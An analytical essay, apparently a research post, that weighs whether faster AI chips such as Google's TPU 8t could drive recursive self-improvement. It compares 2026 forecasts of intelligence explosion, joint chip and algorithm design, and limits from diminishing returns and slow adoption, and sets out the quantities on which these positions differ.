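A small push from better chips could have lasting effects if AI systems used their new abilities to improve AI even faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls progress self-sustaining if it accelerates without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training computation. For this to happen, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The paper's rough estimate, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, is that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents.

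By these figures, the feedback loop has 60% of the strength it needs to keep progress faster. If extra training computation works like an equal gain from algorithms, a better chip would lead to a further gain 60% as large on a logarithmic scale, then one 36% as large, and so on. The gains would total 2.5 times the first, so an initial 1.8-fold increase would eventually raise effective compute more than fourfold. But the gains would keep shrinking, and growth would return to its earlier rate. If the loop had more than 100% of the strength it needs, each gain would be larger than the one before. The estimate of 9% is uncertain and, according to the paper, has been rising.

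Many forecasters who expect the loop to become strong enough don't expect chips to drive it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because developers can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually needs years of manufacturing and construction. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean years of AI progress compressed into months or less.

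Their argument depends on the returns to research effort once AI systems do all the research. If the returns are above 1, the growing number of AI researchers more than makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. At those values, and without other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues warn that these estimates rest on limited data. They also warn that shortages of computation or training data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs could hold progress back.

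A new chip would have little time to contribute to such an explosion. If it took as long to develop as OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip begun at the start of the explosion would arrive long after the tenfold increase. At ten times today's pace, a 1.8-fold gain would bring progress forward by eight days. The chips already in data centres would matter much more. Computing capacity would barely change over such a short time, so an advantage in installed hardware would last through most of the explosion.

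*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback between areas of research, as well as feedback from economic growth, which pays for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a related result, that automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth.

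These results depend partly on how quickly returns diminish in chip research. They also require the feedback to arrive in time, and at Jalapeño's pace, fewer than two full rounds of chip development fit into six years, though generations can overlap. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats the software loop as one of three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion.

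### What the disagreement turns on

Google says it built its training chip, the TPU 8t, to cut the time needed to develop a leading model from months to weeks, and Google Cloud makes the same claim about training time. A pod, the largest group of closely linked chips, has nearly three times the computing performance of a previous-generation pod. If that gain came at no extra cost, a three-month training run would take about one month, and the model would be ready about two months sooner.

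A developer can instead keep the run at three months and train with three times the computation. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the extra computation is equivalent to 4.9 months of progress, more than twice the gain from finishing early. This may be why training runs have become longer even as chips have become faster. Shorter cycles matter most to developers who learn so much from each model that they would rather train several in a row than one large one.

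Other researchers doubt that chips and algorithms can be treated as separate factors. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AI+HW 2035*, call AI and its hardware "inseparably intertwined". The group includes people from Nvidia, Google, AMD and OpenAI as well as universities. They argue that because AI changes within months and hardware over years, designers optimise future chips for current models, while AI researchers write algorithms for older hardware. They want the two fields to design models and chips together and aim for a 1,000-fold gain in the efficiency of training and inference within ten years.

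That target is less ambitious than it sounds. It requires efficiency to double every year, and Google already claims up to twice the performance per watt for its latest generation. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they alone would deliver a 59,000-fold gain over the decade. The comparison is loose because Chen and colleagues measure efficiency by energy, but their target makes most sense if today's algorithmic gains slow down. If progress in computation and algorithms really is inseparable, the head-start formula is only an approximation, because it multiplies separate growth rates for the two.

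*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives two reasons why even rapid technical progress might have limited effects. AI might improve faster at narrow skills, such as optimising algorithms, but not at most economically valuable work. People may also keep their jobs after AI can do them, because adoption is slow or regulation prevents it. If adoption is the main limit, better chips matter chiefly because they make existing abilities cheaper. An 80% improvement equals three or four months of the price decline that *The Price of Progress* measured.

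These positions differ on quantities that researchers could in principle measure. In the table, "feedback" refers to forecasters like Chan and colleagues, "joint design" to Chen and colleagues, and "limits" to those who expect diminishing returns or slow adoption to dominate.

| Positions | Input on which they differ | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers and feedback | Share of development time spent waiting for computation rather than for ideas | No published measurement |
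| Chipmakers and joint design | Share of efficiency gains that chips deliver without new algorithms | Vendors' tests often change both |
| Chipmakers and limits | How much the pace rises with more computation, and how quickly users adopt the results | Gan assumes an elasticity of 0.5 |
| Feedback and joint design | How far algorithms can improve on hardware already installed | Overall gains of 3- to 10-fold a year, made while hardware also improved |
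| Feedback and limits | Returns to research effort once AI does the research | 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas, with wide uncertainty |
| Joint design and limits | Whether each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last | Chip research has needed ever more effort |

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how well thought can replace experiments support opposite sides of the dispute between feedback and limits. AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these companies to report how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Those figures would also show how much of the spending a better inference chip could affect.
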